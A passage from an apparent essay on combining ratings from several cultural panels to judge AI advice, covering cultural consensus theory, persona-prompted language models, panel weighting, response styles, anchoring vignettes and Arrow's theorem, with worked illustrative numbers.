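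No cultural unit is best for every question. For the daughter's question, nations are easier to defend as the unit than usual, because answers about parental care vary with the local supply of care, which states strongly influence. For a question about blasphemy, religion would probably be a better unit.

### Testing whether a group has one answer

Whatever the unit, a single rating summarizes a panel fairly only if its members share an answer. Anthropologists can test for this with *cultural consensus theory*. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) imagined an ethnographer who asks people about a local subject, such as how they classify diseases, without knowing the correct answers or who knows most. Their theory estimates both from the pattern of agreement. Agreement is a sign of knowledge because people who know a subject agree about it more often, as tennis players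 do about the rules of tennis compared with people who have never played.

The theory assumes that one set of correct answers, the *answer key*, applies to everybody and that all the questions are equally hard. It also assumes that people answer independently, so they agree only to the extent that each of them knows the key, apart from lucky guesses.

Let *D*ᵢ be person *i*'s *competence*, the probability that the person knows the answer to a question. Someone who does not know picks one of the *L* possible answers at random. Two people *i* and *j* then give the same answer with probability

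*M*ᵢⱼ = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*

because either both know it, or at least one of them guesses and they match by chance. Rearranging gives

*D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ = (*L* × *M*ᵢⱼ − 1)/(*L* − 1)

The ethnographer can count matches and so calculate the right-hand side for every pair of people. The results form a table, the *agreement matrix*, with a row and a column for each person.

Romney and colleagues tried this on a quiz of 40 true-or-false questions because they could look up the answers afterwards. Students 5 and 9 gave the same answer to 34 questions, so *M* was 0.85 and the product of their competences was 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70. Student 2 matched student 5 on 27 questions and student 9 on 25, which gives products of 0.35 and 0.25. These three products are enough to solve for the three competences. The estimate for student 5 is √(0.70 × 0.35 / 0.25) = 0.99, and the estimates for students 9 and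 2 are 0.71 and 0.35. Their real scores, corrected for guessing, were 0.80, 0.80 and 0.35, in the same order.

More people make the estimates steadier. A group of *N* people has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs but only *N* competences, so the equations rarely have an exact solution. Researchers find the best fit with factor analysis, a method for explaining a table of correlations with a few underlying factors. Across all 41 students who took the quiz, the estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the true answers.

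Factor analysis also tests whether the group shares one answer key. If so, a single factor, competence, should account for all the agreement beyond chance. The first factor should be several times as large as the second (researchers commonly require at least three times), and nobody should have a negative value on the first. In the quiz, the first two factors had sizes of 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of just over five.

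The last step is to estimate the answer key, giving more weight to more competent respondents. If someone with a competence of 0.8 answers "true" and someone with 0.2 answers "false", the probability of "true" is 0.857. This recovered 39 of the 40 answers. The method recovers what a group believes, including its mistakes. It missed one answer because most of the students wrongly believed that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton.

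The wording of the question matters in the daughter's case because Romney and colleagues require questions about a shared belief system, not "idiosyncratic preferences". "What do people here think a daughter should do?" meets this requirement, but "What do you think she should do?" may not. Their formal model also requires categorical answers. Susan Weller's 2007 guide, *Cultural consensus theory*, describes an informal version that makes fewer assumptions, and researchers have since analysed ratings using correlations instead of matches.

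One rating could reasonably represent P4's members if they passed the test on a few dozen questions about family duty. Otherwise, the synthesiser should look for subgroups before averaging. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) uses a later model that allows several answer keys in one sample, which could show whether a panel's rating of 3 comes from two groups with opposing views.

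The theory does not justify weighting the five panels by competence. Three replies are far too few for a proper analysis, but P1's and P4's ratings correlate at −0.96, and if the negative correlation is real, the two panels do not share an answer key. A synthesiser that calculated competence scores anyway would give a panel less weight just for disagreeing with the rest.

### People and models in ten countries

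In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied consensus theory to World Values Survey answers from people in ten countries and to answers from language models responding as people from those countries. Five of the countries have little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five have a lot (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). Ten models each answered under six prompts, giving 60 sets of answers for each country. Pothugunta and Lalor then estimated one consensus for the people and another for the models in each of 12 subject areas.

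They compared how often the two consensus answers matched and how closely each group agreed within itself, measured by the share of the variation that the first factor explains. The table covers four of the subject areas. A positive number in the last two columns means the models agreed more closely than the people.

| Subject area | Same answer, less diverse countries | Same answer, more diverse countries | Difference in tightness, less diverse | Difference in tightness, more diverse |
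|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.176 | +0.167 |
| Corruption | 0.88 | 0.80 | +0.121 | +0.228 |
| Science and technology | 0.48 | 0.36 | +0.150 | +0.202 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.36 | 0.44 | −0.305 | −0.031 |

On religion and corruption, the models mostly matched the human consensus but overstated its strength. On science and technology, they agreed with one another, but usually on answers that differed from the human ones. On happiness in the less diverse countries, people agreed with one another much more than the models did. Across all 12 areas and both groups of countries, the models agreed more closely than people did in 18 of 24 comparisons.

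The models' answers may cluster this tightly partly because of the study's design. Giving the same model six prompts with its randomness switched off is close to asking one person the same question six times, whereas the survey's respondents are different people. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also no longer current. The pattern is still a warning for anyone who wants to use models as panels, because a synthesiser given only the models' answers would often overstate how united a culture is.

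### Duplicate panels and Galton's problem

The list of cultures can change the verdict even when the ratings stay the same. Suppose that P4 is a country with two official languages, and that a revised list gives each language its own panel. If both new panels rate the replies exactly as P4 did, reply A's average falls from 3.6 to 3.17, while replies B and C now both average 3.5, so reply A drops from first to last.

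Merging panels can change the result just as much. P1 and P2 gave identical ratings, and a critic might say they are one culture counted twice. If they become one panel, reply B wins with 3.75, ahead of C with 3.5 and A with 3.25. None of these lists is dishonest. A list of real nations has the same weakness, since it would give the Nordic countries five panels for fewer than 30 million people and India one panel for more than a billion.

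Anthropologists have known a version of this difficulty since 1888, when Edward Tylor presented data on the marriage customs of some 350 peoples to the Anthropological Institute. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the cases were independent, since some peoples might have borrowed their customs from neighbours or inherited them from a common ancestor. Tylor could then have been counting copies of one original as separate cases. This became known as *Galton's problem*.

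Modern cultures are not independent cases either. Empires, missionaries and migrants have carried customs across the world, and White and colleagues' finding about religion is consistent with shared traditions keeping distant populations similar. Surveys in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 also show that countries with similar incomes per head have held similar values. Five panels may therefore provide much less evidence than five independent panels would.

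This may be a reason to give some panels less weight, depending on why the synthesiser consults them. A copied opinion adds little if the synthesiser treats the panels as witnesses, whose agreement is evidence that a piece of advice is good. But copying doesn't matter if it treats them as parties with a right to be heard, just as two sisters who learned their politics from the same father still get a vote each. People who object to duplicate panels often think of them as witnesses, while people who object to merging panels tend to think of them as parties.

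A partial remedy is to group similar panels, give each group equal weight, and divide that weight among its members. With P1 and P2 in one group, P4 and P5 in another and P3 alone, reply A averages 3.83 and the other two 3.33. Splitting P4 within its group now lowers reply A's average only to 3.78, so it stays first. But P3 gets a third of the total weight, twice as much as any other panel, only because no other panel resembles it. People who disagree about which panels to list may also disagree about how to group them. A synthesiser can at least repeat the calculation with several plausible lists and report whether the verdict changes.

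### Equal, population and stake-based weights

Weights can correct a lopsided list, but they need their own justification. The three most obvious schemes each rank a different reply first on the invented ratings. Population weights use the shares assumed earlier, with P4 and P5 at 40 per cent each. Stake-based weights give P4 60 per cent and P1 40 per cent, on the assumption that the mother and the rest of the family live in P4's culture and the job is in P1's.

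| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | **3.6** | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Population | 2.2 | **4.5** | 3.8 |
| Stake | 2.6 | 3.4 | **3.6** |

**Equal weights** protect small cultures from being outvoted on everything. They also suit the view of panels as witnesses, since a culture doesn't become wiser by having more members. Their great weakness, as splitting P4 showed, is that the verdict depends on how many entries the list has.

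**Population weights** don't have this weakness. If P4 splits into halves with 20 per cent each, every average stays the same. They also count each person equally. But large cultures can make the others almost irrelevant. Even if P1, P2 and P3 all gave reply B the lowest rating and reply C the highest, C would only tie with B at 4.2. Somebody also has to decide which population to count. If a company counts its own users, it will give more weight to countries where more people can afford its product. Weighting by the square root of population is a compromise. Reply B still wins, with 3.96, but splitting a panel again increases its total influence, because the square roots of two halves add up to about 1.4 times the square root of the whole.

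**Stake-based weights** give people a say in proportion to how much a decision affects them. If only P1 and P4 count, reply C wins as long as P4's share is between 40 per cent and two thirds, so the synthesiser doesn't need to measure the stakes precisely. But it does need to decide what counts as a stake, and the panels may disagree about that. P4 might include the aunts and cousins who would have to step in, while P1 might count only the mother and daughter.

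Weighting cultures by their stake in the outcome seems best in the daughter's case, because it is fairly clear whom her decision affects. A benchmark or reward signal for a model used worldwide affects too many people to list, so population weights are probably a better starting point, perhaps with a minimum for small cultures. Equal weights are reasonable when someone can defend every entry on the list of cultures, which is rare.

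### People, surveys and personas

If recruited people supply the ratings, they can read the actual replies and explain their answers, so the synthesiser could ask P5 whether better care would change its rating. But finding these people takes time and money, and recruiters tend to reach the educated and well connected first, as UNESCO did in 1947.

The number of people a panel needs depends on what the synthesiser wants to know. Romney and colleagues expect six to ten informants to be enough to establish the answer key where agreement is high, and four students, two of them rather poor at the quiz, were enough to get 37 of the 40 answers right. A panel that small can show what a culture regards as proper, but a synthesiser who wants to know how opinion divides on a contested question needs a larger, carefully chosen sample.

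Surveys offer such samples, often with a thousand or more people per country, but the questions and dates are fixed. In the Chinese survey of 2018, nearly everyone agreed that people have a duty to care for ill parents, but their answers don't show what they would think of a daughter who delays her decision for a month, or why.

A language model with a *persona*, an instruction to answer as a member of a given culture, can rate any reply within seconds, but its ratings may not resemble those of real people. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, tested this in Singapore, which has Chinese, Malay and Indian communities. They took 2,012 people's answers to 214 survey questions and formed 98 subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, such as Chinese Buddhists or Malays aged 55 to 64. The model had to give each subgroup's most common answer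 to a question, and a subgroup was included only for questions that at least 30 of its members had answered.

GPT-4.1, the best of the commercial models tested, was right 57.4 per cent of the time. Even this score may overstate its knowledge of the subgroups. On 49 of the 214 questions, the subgroups all had the same most common answer, so a model could get those right from general knowledge of Singapore.

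Tan and colleagues then trained seven small open models on the answers of 50 subgroups and tested them on the other 48, which combined the same traits in new ways. Average accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points, from about 45 to 62 per cent. The best model, Sailor2, improved from 35.6 to 72 per cent and scored higher than GPT-4.1. But when the models wrote free answers instead of choosing numbers, the improvement was small and often not statistically significant.

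Accuracy varied between subgroups. Before training, the open models were right on average 38 per cent of the time for Malays aged 35 to 44 and 49 per cent for Chinese aged 16 to 24. They also did better for men and for Christians. Training narrowed the relative gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served subgroups from 0.24 to 0.18, but widened the gap in how far the answers were from the right ones from 0.28 to about 0.34. In a synthesis, some cultures would therefore have a less faithful speaker than others, even if every panel had the same formal weight.

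This study covers one country, and newer models may do better. It also sets the models a lenient target, the most common answer in each subgroup. That answer leaves out everyone who disagrees with it, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this may silence minorities within each group.

Other recent work suggests that models do flatten groups in this way. Pothugunta and Lalor cite a 2025 paper by Saha and colleagues as evidence that models often stereotype users by country, and another by Zhang and colleagues that warns of an "algorithmic monoculture". *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Kim and colleagues that social personas change a model's moral decisions more than the same traits change people's. A persona can therefore exaggerate the difference between two groups while erasing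 the differences within each. One likely cause is that models learn about a group from what people have written about it, much of it by outsiders.

### Why five personas are not five voices

If one model plays all five panels, the panels share its training data and its blind spots. Dao-Sy and colleagues describe each persona's answer as the country's true preference plus independent noise, and concede that this is a simplification because all the personas share one model. If the noise really were independent, averaging would remove most of it. If the errors of any two personas have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* personas are worth only

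*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* at 0.8, an invented figure, five personas are worth 1.19 voices and fifty are worth 1.24. However many more the synthesiser adds, it never gets beyond 1.25. Letting the personas debate doesn't solve this, since the same model is still on every side.

A shared error can also bring the model's default into the verdict. Suppose each persona's rating is the average of its culture's true rating and the cautious default used earlier. The personas' averages are then the same as with honest panels and a biased synthesiser, and reply C wins. But here the synthesiser averages fairly and the default is already in the ratings, so replacing the synthesiser would not reveal the error.

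Agreement among personas is not reassuring either. Dao-Sy and colleagues gave each country four personas, three for different age groups and one for the country as a whole. They ran the consensus test on these personas and found one coherent consensus in every country, with the personas splitting on only about one scenario in ten. This would be good evidence of a shared culture if four people had answered separately, but the answers came from four prompts to one model, so the agreement may only reflect the model.

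Where survey answers exist, a synthesiser could better check whether the personas are independent by marking each persona's answers right or wrong against those of the people it represents. In consensus theory, independent respondents may give very similar answers, but their marks should hardly correlate. If the personas keep getting the same questions wrong, they are not independent, however different their names and backgrounds sound.

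### What can be said for personas

Defenders of personas can point out that the realistic alternative is often no panel at all, since a moderator who must decide tonight can't recruit 98 human panels. Human panels have biases too, and are usually harder to rerun to identify those biases.

Evidence also suggests that grounding personas in survey data helps. Dao-Sy and colleagues tested their method on dilemmas about whom a car should spare in a crash, comparing the models with preferences from 20 countries based on millions of human judgements. They built the personas from World Values Survey data and combined their answers with a running average for each country. This brought six of seven models between 10 and 24 per cent closer to the human preferences, and the smallest model 3 per cent closer. A plain paragraph about a country's values had almost no effect on the models. Even with the survey-based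 personas, most of the original distance remained, and crash dilemmas have little in common with decisions about caring for a widowed mother.

For the daughter's case, a synthesiser could first put the survey question about ill parents to a varied set of Dutch and Chinese personas and check whether the share who agree matches the survey's figure for each country. A model that fails this check should not rate replies for either country. Passing is weaker evidence, because the model may have seen the published results in training, and because the survey's respondents never compared replies A, B and C. Only people from those cultures can supply that comparison, and a reasonable start would be to have sixteen from each rate the three replies and give their reasons.

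## Making ratings from different cultures comparable

Every average so far has counted a 4 from one panel as the same amount of approval as a 4 from another. Suppose instead that P1 and P2 like the ends of the scale, and write 5 and 1 where the other panels would write 4 and 2. In the other panels' terms, reply B then averages 3.6, reply C 3.4 and reply A 3.2. The raw ratings gave exactly the reverse order, and nobody in P1 or P2 has changed their mind about the daughter. (All calculations with the five panels are still illustrations.)

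### Habits of answering

A *response style* is a habit of using a rating scale in a particular way, regardless of what is being rated. People with an extreme style favour the ends of the scale, people with a midpoint style favour the middle, and people with an agreeing style (acquiescence) tend to agree with any statement. According to *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles*, an agreeing style can raise averages on positively worded questions, and a midpoint style distorts a rating most when the person's real opinion is far from the middle. Language models used as judges also show response styles, such as avoiding low scores.

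Countries differ in these habits. *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, by Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, describes an earlier comparison of seven surveys, each covering at least 34 nations. In six of them, nations that agreed with many unrelated statements in one survey tended to do so in the others, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.7. The surveys used different questions and samples, so a shared habit of agreeing explains this better than shared opinions. The exception was the seventh survey, GLOBE, which had asked people about others in their society. Research on business managers in 38 nations found that managers agreed more in collectivist cultures, where people tend to put the group's goals before their own, and gave more extreme answers in individualist ones.

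A synthesiser can't correct for acquiescence, the tendency to agree, by subtracting a fixed amount for each country, because the amount depends on how researchers ask. Smith and colleagues studied 55 cultural groups in 33 nations with two formats. When people agreed or disagreed with statements, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that favour harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence. When people read a short portrait of somebody and rated how similar they were to that person, it was strongest in cultures that favour self-reliance and consistency. In a study of 26 countries, the management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing found that people gave more middle answers to questionnaires in English and more extreme answers to those in their own language. If P1 answered in its own language and P4 in English, that might explain part of the difference between them.

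Response styles can also produce doubtful findings about culture. Sorokowski and colleagues had reported that love experiences grow more intense as countries develop, up to a point, and then become less intense. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, reanalysed the data, which came from 45 countries and used a nine-point scale. Without a correction for extreme answering, they found the same curve, with an estimated bend of −0.06 (95 per cent interval −0.10 to −0.02). With the correction, the estimate shrank to −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.01). Because this interval includes zero, the relationship may have no bend at all. The curve may still be real, but a synthesiser should be wary of any cultural difference that appears only when response styles are ignored.

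Ulitzsch and colleagues add that no correction is clearly the best, and they recommend trying several. Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2023) give a reason to do so in *Correcting for Extreme Response Style*. They compared two widely used statistical models and found that the models define extreme answering differently and therefore assign different probabilities to the same answers.

### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

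People can also use a scale differently because they compare themselves with different people. Heine, Lehman and colleagues, in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call this the *reference-group effect*. (A Likert scale runs from, for example, "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".) They explain it with height. If the average man is 173 centimetres tall in one culture and 183 in another, a man of 175 in the first will feel a little tall and a man of 180 in the second a little short, so the shorter man would rate himself as taller. The distortion grows with the real difference between the cultures, which is what the researcher wants to measure.

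Many psychologists believed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but Heine and colleagues noted that only 42 of 76 published comparisons of questionnaire scores supported this, when chance alone would give 38. They then asked 14 specialists on Japan whether each of 23 statements from a standard questionnaire suited Japanese people or North Americans better. On balance, the specialists' answers supported the common belief for every statement.

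To find out why, Heine and colleagues recruited people who knew both cultures: 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. When the questionnaire named no comparison group, the Canadians scored higher on independence but not lower on interdependence. When participants compared themselves with people from the other country, the Canadians scored clearly higher on independence and clearly lower on interdependence, as expected. When participants compared themselves with their own compatriots, the difference in independence disappeared and the Canadians scored higher on interdependence.

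The experiment gives convincing evidence that the comparison group changes the answers, but weaker evidence about which answers are right. Asking Canadians how they differ from "most Japanese" could lead them to repeat a stereotype, and the specialists may share it. Some psychologists conclude instead that the published scores are sound and the common belief is wrong.

A more recent preprint, *What’s wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, looks for the effect in self-rated social status. If people compared themselves only with others in their own country, these ratings should not rise with national wealth. They do rise strongly with it in two international surveys, so the preprint concludes that researchers can take Likert scores more nearly at face value. That conclusion is too strong, because a partial reference-group effect would weaken the correlation without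 removing it, and people may have a better idea of how rich they are by world standards than of how dutiful they are. The finding is still evidence against assuming that the effect is always large enough to hide a real difference.

The five panels rate advice rather than themselves, but the advice they usually hear could have a similar effect on their ratings. Reply C might seem daring and earn a 4 for its boldness in a culture where everybody tells daughters to stay, but seem timid in one where everybody tells them to go.

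### Three levels of invariance

Psychologists test whether scores are comparable by asking several questions about one attitude. They assume that a person's answer to each question is

*x* = *τ* + *λη* + error

where *η* is the strength of the attitude, *λ* is how much the answer rises when the attitude strengthens by one unit, and *τ* is the expected answer when *η* is zero. *Measurement invariance* means that parts of this equation are the same in every culture. Researchers distinguish three levels, each of which includes the one before it.

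| Level | What is the same across cultures | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which attitude | Whether the attitude has the same structure |
| Metric | Also *λ*, for every question | How the attitude relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also *τ*, for every question | Average levels of the attitude |

Suppose people in one culture answer according to *x* = 1 + *η* and people in another according to *x* = 2 + *η*, where *η* is the strength of their attitude. In both cultures, the answer rises by one point when the attitude strengthens by one unit, so *λ* is the same and the answers have metric invariance. They don't have scalar invariance, because the intercepts differ. A person whose attitude has strength 2 would answer 3 in the first culture and 4 in the second, so average answers would differ even if average attitudes were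 the same. If the second equation were *x* = 2 + 0.5*η*, the answers would not have metric invariance either, because the same change in attitude would raise the answer by only half as much in the second culture.

The tests can't detect a habit that affects all the questions alike. If people in one culture add a point to every answer, the estimates will overstate their attitude and the test won't show it. Questions worded in opposite directions help to reveal a habit of agreeing, because people who agree both that a daughter must stay and that she is free to leave are either agreeing out of habit or torn. The tests also need more than three replies, so the panels would have to answer more questions.

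### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, look for a fixed reference point outside the attitude being measured. They quote an example from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state, but its residents report the most illness. In Bihar, where lives are shorter and medical care is poor, people report some of the least illness. Ranking the states' health by these reports would almost reverse the correct order.

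One way to make ratings from different cultures comparable is to use an *anchoring vignette*, a short description of an invented person whom everybody rates. Researchers tried it on political efficacy, meaning how much say people have in getting the government to deal with issues that interest them.

1. Respondents rate their own say on a five-point scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say".
2. They use the same scale to rate five invented people, all of whom lack clean drinking water. Alison has the most say, because her neighbours support an opposition candidate who looks likely to win. Jane thinks it would be futile to vote for the opposition. Moses has the least, since he cannot vote and suffers in silence.
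3. The researcher replaces each self-rating with its position among the vignettes. With *J* vignettes there are 2*J* + 1 positions. With only Moses and Jane, for example, position 1 is below Moses, 2 is level with him, 3 is between the two, 4 is level with Jane and 5 is above her.

Suppose one woman rates herself 4, Moses 1 and Jane 5, which puts her in position 3. A man rates himself 3, Moses 1 and Jane 2, which puts him in position 5. He has more say than she does, even though he rated himself lower.

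In 2002 the team surveyed 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three provinces of Mexico. Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in an election that observers widely declared free and fair, which had not happened in China. Yet in the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexican respondents did. Correcting the answers with the vignettes reversed the ranking, and 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below Moses. The samples were pretests and did not represent either country, but the correction moved the result towards what anyone familiar with the two political systems would expect. King's team also compared eyesight in Slovakia and China, where they could check self-ratings against an eye chart. The chart showed better sight in Slovakia. The raw self-ratings showed the opposite, but the corrected ratings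 agreed with the chart.

The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves and for the invented people. It fails if respondents who feel inferior demand more of themselves before they claim "a lot of say". *Vignette equivalence* means that everybody sees the same amount of the quality in each vignette, apart from random error. It fails if some readers think Jane's trouble is about elections and others think it is about personal connections.

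Later critics have focused on these assumptions. In 2011, Teresa Bago d'Uva and other economists tested them on older people in England, using objective measures of physical and mental functioning. They rejected both, although they could not reject response consistency for mental functioning under a weaker test. If the assumptions can fail within one country, on a subject as concrete as walking, there is reason to doubt them in comparisons between countries.

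Vignette equivalence and response consistency are even harder to satisfy for moral advice. A synthesiser could ask every panel to rate the same two replies, one terrible and one excellent, as anchors. If the anchors concern families, the panels may actually disagree about how good they are, which violates vignette equivalence. If the anchors concern something neutral, such as how to repair a tap, the panels may well agree about them but judge family duty more strictly than plumbing, which violates response consistency. The best candidates are probably pieces of family advice that no culture is likely to defend, and the synthesiser should test these with a few people first. King and colleagues also regard pretests and interviews as the main safeguard for their assumptions.

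### What each rule requires of the scale

How much these problems matter depends on the aggregation rule, because different rules use different information from the ratings. Sen made this point in general terms in his work on social choice. Let *u*ᵢ(*y*) be panel *i*'s rating of reply *y*, and suppose the synthesiser cannot tell whether the panel's actual approval is *u*ᵢ or some transformation of it. A rule is then safe only if it ranks the replies the same way under every transformation the synthesiser cannot exclude.

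| Rule | Transformations that never change its ranking | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | *u*ᵢ → *a*ᵢ + *b* × *u*ᵢ, with one positive *b* for all panels | Comparable units |
| Highest lowest rating (the worst-off rule) | *u*ᵢ → *f*(*u*ᵢ), with one increasing *f* for all panels | Comparable levels |
| Highest product | *u*ᵢ → *b*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ, with any positive *b*ᵢ for each panel | A meaningful zero |
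| Rankings only | *u*ᵢ → *f*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ), with any increasing *f*ᵢ for each panel | Neither units nor levels |

An **average** needs comparable units because it sets one panel's gain against another's loss, but it does not need comparable levels. Suppose P1 is so agreeable that all its ratings are three points too high. Subtracting the three points lowers every reply's average by 0.6, so the order stays A, C, B. However, a stretched scale distorts the average, as the extreme answers of P1 and P2 showed at the start.

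A **worst-off rule** needs rating levels to be comparable across panels, because it depends on which panel is worse off. On the raw ratings it chooses reply C, whose lowest rating is 3. Subtracting three points from P1's ratings of A, B and C makes them 2, −2 and 0. The lowest ratings are then 1 for A, −2 for B and 0 for C, so the rule chooses A. An agreeing style can therefore change the worst-off rule's choice even when it doesn't change which reply has the highest average.

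A **product** does not require the panels to use the same unit. If P1 doubled all its ratings, each reply's product would double and the order would stay the same. But a product does require a meaningful zero. On the scale from 1 to 5, the products are 250 for A, 100 for B and 432 for C. If a designer numbered the same five answers 6 to 10, the products would be 42,000, 32,400 and 41,472, and A would overtake C. A plausible zero might be the value of getting no advice, but a scale from "bad advice" to "good advice" doesn't include that point.

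A **ranking rule** doesn't need these adjustments. It uses only the order of each panel's ratings, so response styles can't affect it unless they change that order. However, it ignores how strongly each panel prefers one option to another. P1 and P2 each rate C two points above B, while P3, P4 and P5 each rate B one point above C. The average puts C ahead by 0.2, but a majority vote between the two puts B ahead by three panels to two.

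The level of invariance needed also depends on the rule used to combine the ratings. Averaging across panels requires something like metric invariance, while finding the worst-off panel requires something like scalar invariance, which is much harder to establish.

### Style or disapproval

A common way to correct for response styles is to rescale each panel's ratings so that its lowest rating becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

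| Reply | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Reply A stays first, but B now beats C because of P3's ratings. P3 gave the replies 5, 4 and 3, and the correction turns its 3 for delay into a 0, the same score that P4's 1 for leaving receives. This restores an objection hidden by the raw ratings if P3 avoids low numbers out of politeness, but invents one if P3 really thinks delay is acceptable. If a synthesiser instead assumes that P4 likes extreme numbers and moves its 1 towards the middle, this may erase a real conviction that the daughter would be doing wrong.

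Rescaling also leaves the worst-off rule unable to choose between the replies. Each reply is the least favourite of at least one panel, so every reply's lowest score becomes 0. This makes rescaling unsuitable for a synthesiser who cares about acceptability.

Researchers disagree about whether response style is an error. Smith and colleagues observe that projects such as the World Values Survey do not model it, and so implicitly treat a tendency to agree as part of the values they study. They argue that researchers must always estimate the effects of response style, but that whether to discount them depends on the subject. For example, panel members might agree with every reply about a family quarrel because they dislike conflict, and that dislike is relevant to the quarrel.

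Evidence from outside the three ratings can help to separate style from value. If P3 also avoids low numbers when it rates restaurants or bus timetables, the habit is probably a style, but if it does so only for advice about families, the habit is more likely to reflect an opinion. Changing the answer format or the language, or reversing the wording of a question, should also help the synthesiser to detect a style, because an opinion should mostly stay the same under these changes.

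Anchors offer a more direct check. King and colleagues give a simple formula for a rating *y* when the same person has rated a low vignette *z*₁ and a high one *z*₂:

corrected rating = (*y* − *z*₁) / (*z*₂ − *z*₁)

The low anchor here could be a reply telling the daughter to leave without arranging any care. If P3 rates this anchor 1 and an excellent reply 5, it does use the bottom of the scale, and its 3 for delay becomes (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If P3 rates the low anchor 3 instead, its 3 for delay becomes 0. If the other four panels rate the anchors 1 and 5, C keeps its lead over B in the first case and ties with it at 0.50 in the second.

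### Asking people to compare

The synthesiser can show people two replies and ask which is better, instead of correcting their ratings. This pairwise method avoids differences in how people use a rating scale, which helps explain why developers of language models use it so much. But it cannot show whether a panel finds both replies intolerable, and it may be a poor guide to what a person wants when that person's values conflict.

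Flanigan and Si (2026) study this second problem mathematically in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. In their model, a person with several priorities answers questions about single cases, and a computer program infers a general rule from the answers. Some priorities concern the rule as a whole. Suppose the rule must assign two identical goods, one at a time, to Ana or Ben, and an egalitarian wants each of them to get one. Asked who should get the first good, she would need to know who gets the second. Her egalitarian reasons for Ana and Ben balance exactly, so her answer depends on her other priorities. If she cares 99 per cent about equality and 1 per cent about family, and Ana is her sister, the program will infer that only family matters and give Ana both goods. More questions of the same kind would not help. A panel that wants sons and daughters to receive the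 same advice has a similar problem, because it cannot express this by comparing replies to one daughter.

Other people have priorities that do apply to single cases but conflict with each other. Flanigan and Si distinguish this conflict from indifference, where nothing important favours either option. When people have to pick one option, their choice reveals neither conflict nor indifference. Flanigan and Si reviewed 20 interviews in which people had compared candidates for a kidney transplant, and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18.

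They then simulated people who, when undecided, flipped a coin, followed their top priority or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The learner's estimates of how much each priority mattered were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. Its choices lost at most 2.6 per cent of the available value on average, but between 17 and 39 per cent in the worst single case.

Letting people answer "undecided" greatly reduced the error. In one simulation with moderate indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 with this option, on a scale where 2 is the maximum. Forcing people to choose left an error of 0.16, even though the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as the learner assumed. Discarding the undecided answers produced the largest error, 0.34. Letting people say why they were undecided made almost no difference.

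These simulations model single individuals, not cultures, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might choose "undecided" to save effort. The learner also picked its own questions, which may have increased the benefit. Still, the option adds almost no work for a panel, and it would let raters record that two replies are on a par in Chang's sense. For the daughter's case, the synthesiser could ask each rater to rate the three replies and the two anchors, then compare the replies in pairs with "undecided" allowed. If a rater gives C a higher number than B but prefers B when comparing them, the synthesiser should ask why before using either answer.

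## What no rule for combining judgements can do

Comparing replies in pairs avoids the rating scale, but the panels' answers may not fit together into a ranking. Suppose that P1 has come to like delay better than leaving, while P3 and P4 rank the replies as before. (All calculations with panels in this section are illustrations.)

| Panel | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | C: delay | A: leave | B: stay |
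| P3 | A: leave | B: stay | C: delay |
| P4 | B: stay | C: delay | A: leave |

P1 and P3 prefer leaving (A) to staying (B), P3 and P4 prefer staying to delay (C), and P4 and P1 prefer delay to leaving. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although no panel contradicts itself. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. In the full table of five panels, P1's change of mind alone would produce the same cycle, with a three-to-two majority on every pair.

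A committee could still decide by voting between two replies, then between the winner and the third. But the reply left out of the first vote would win, so whoever sets the agenda would in effect choose the advice.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of turning individual rankings into a collective one would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for such a rule, which in terms of panels and replies are:

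- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that the panels might submit.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every panel prefers one reply to another, the collective ranking agrees.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no panel whose preferences prevail on every pair, whatever the others think.
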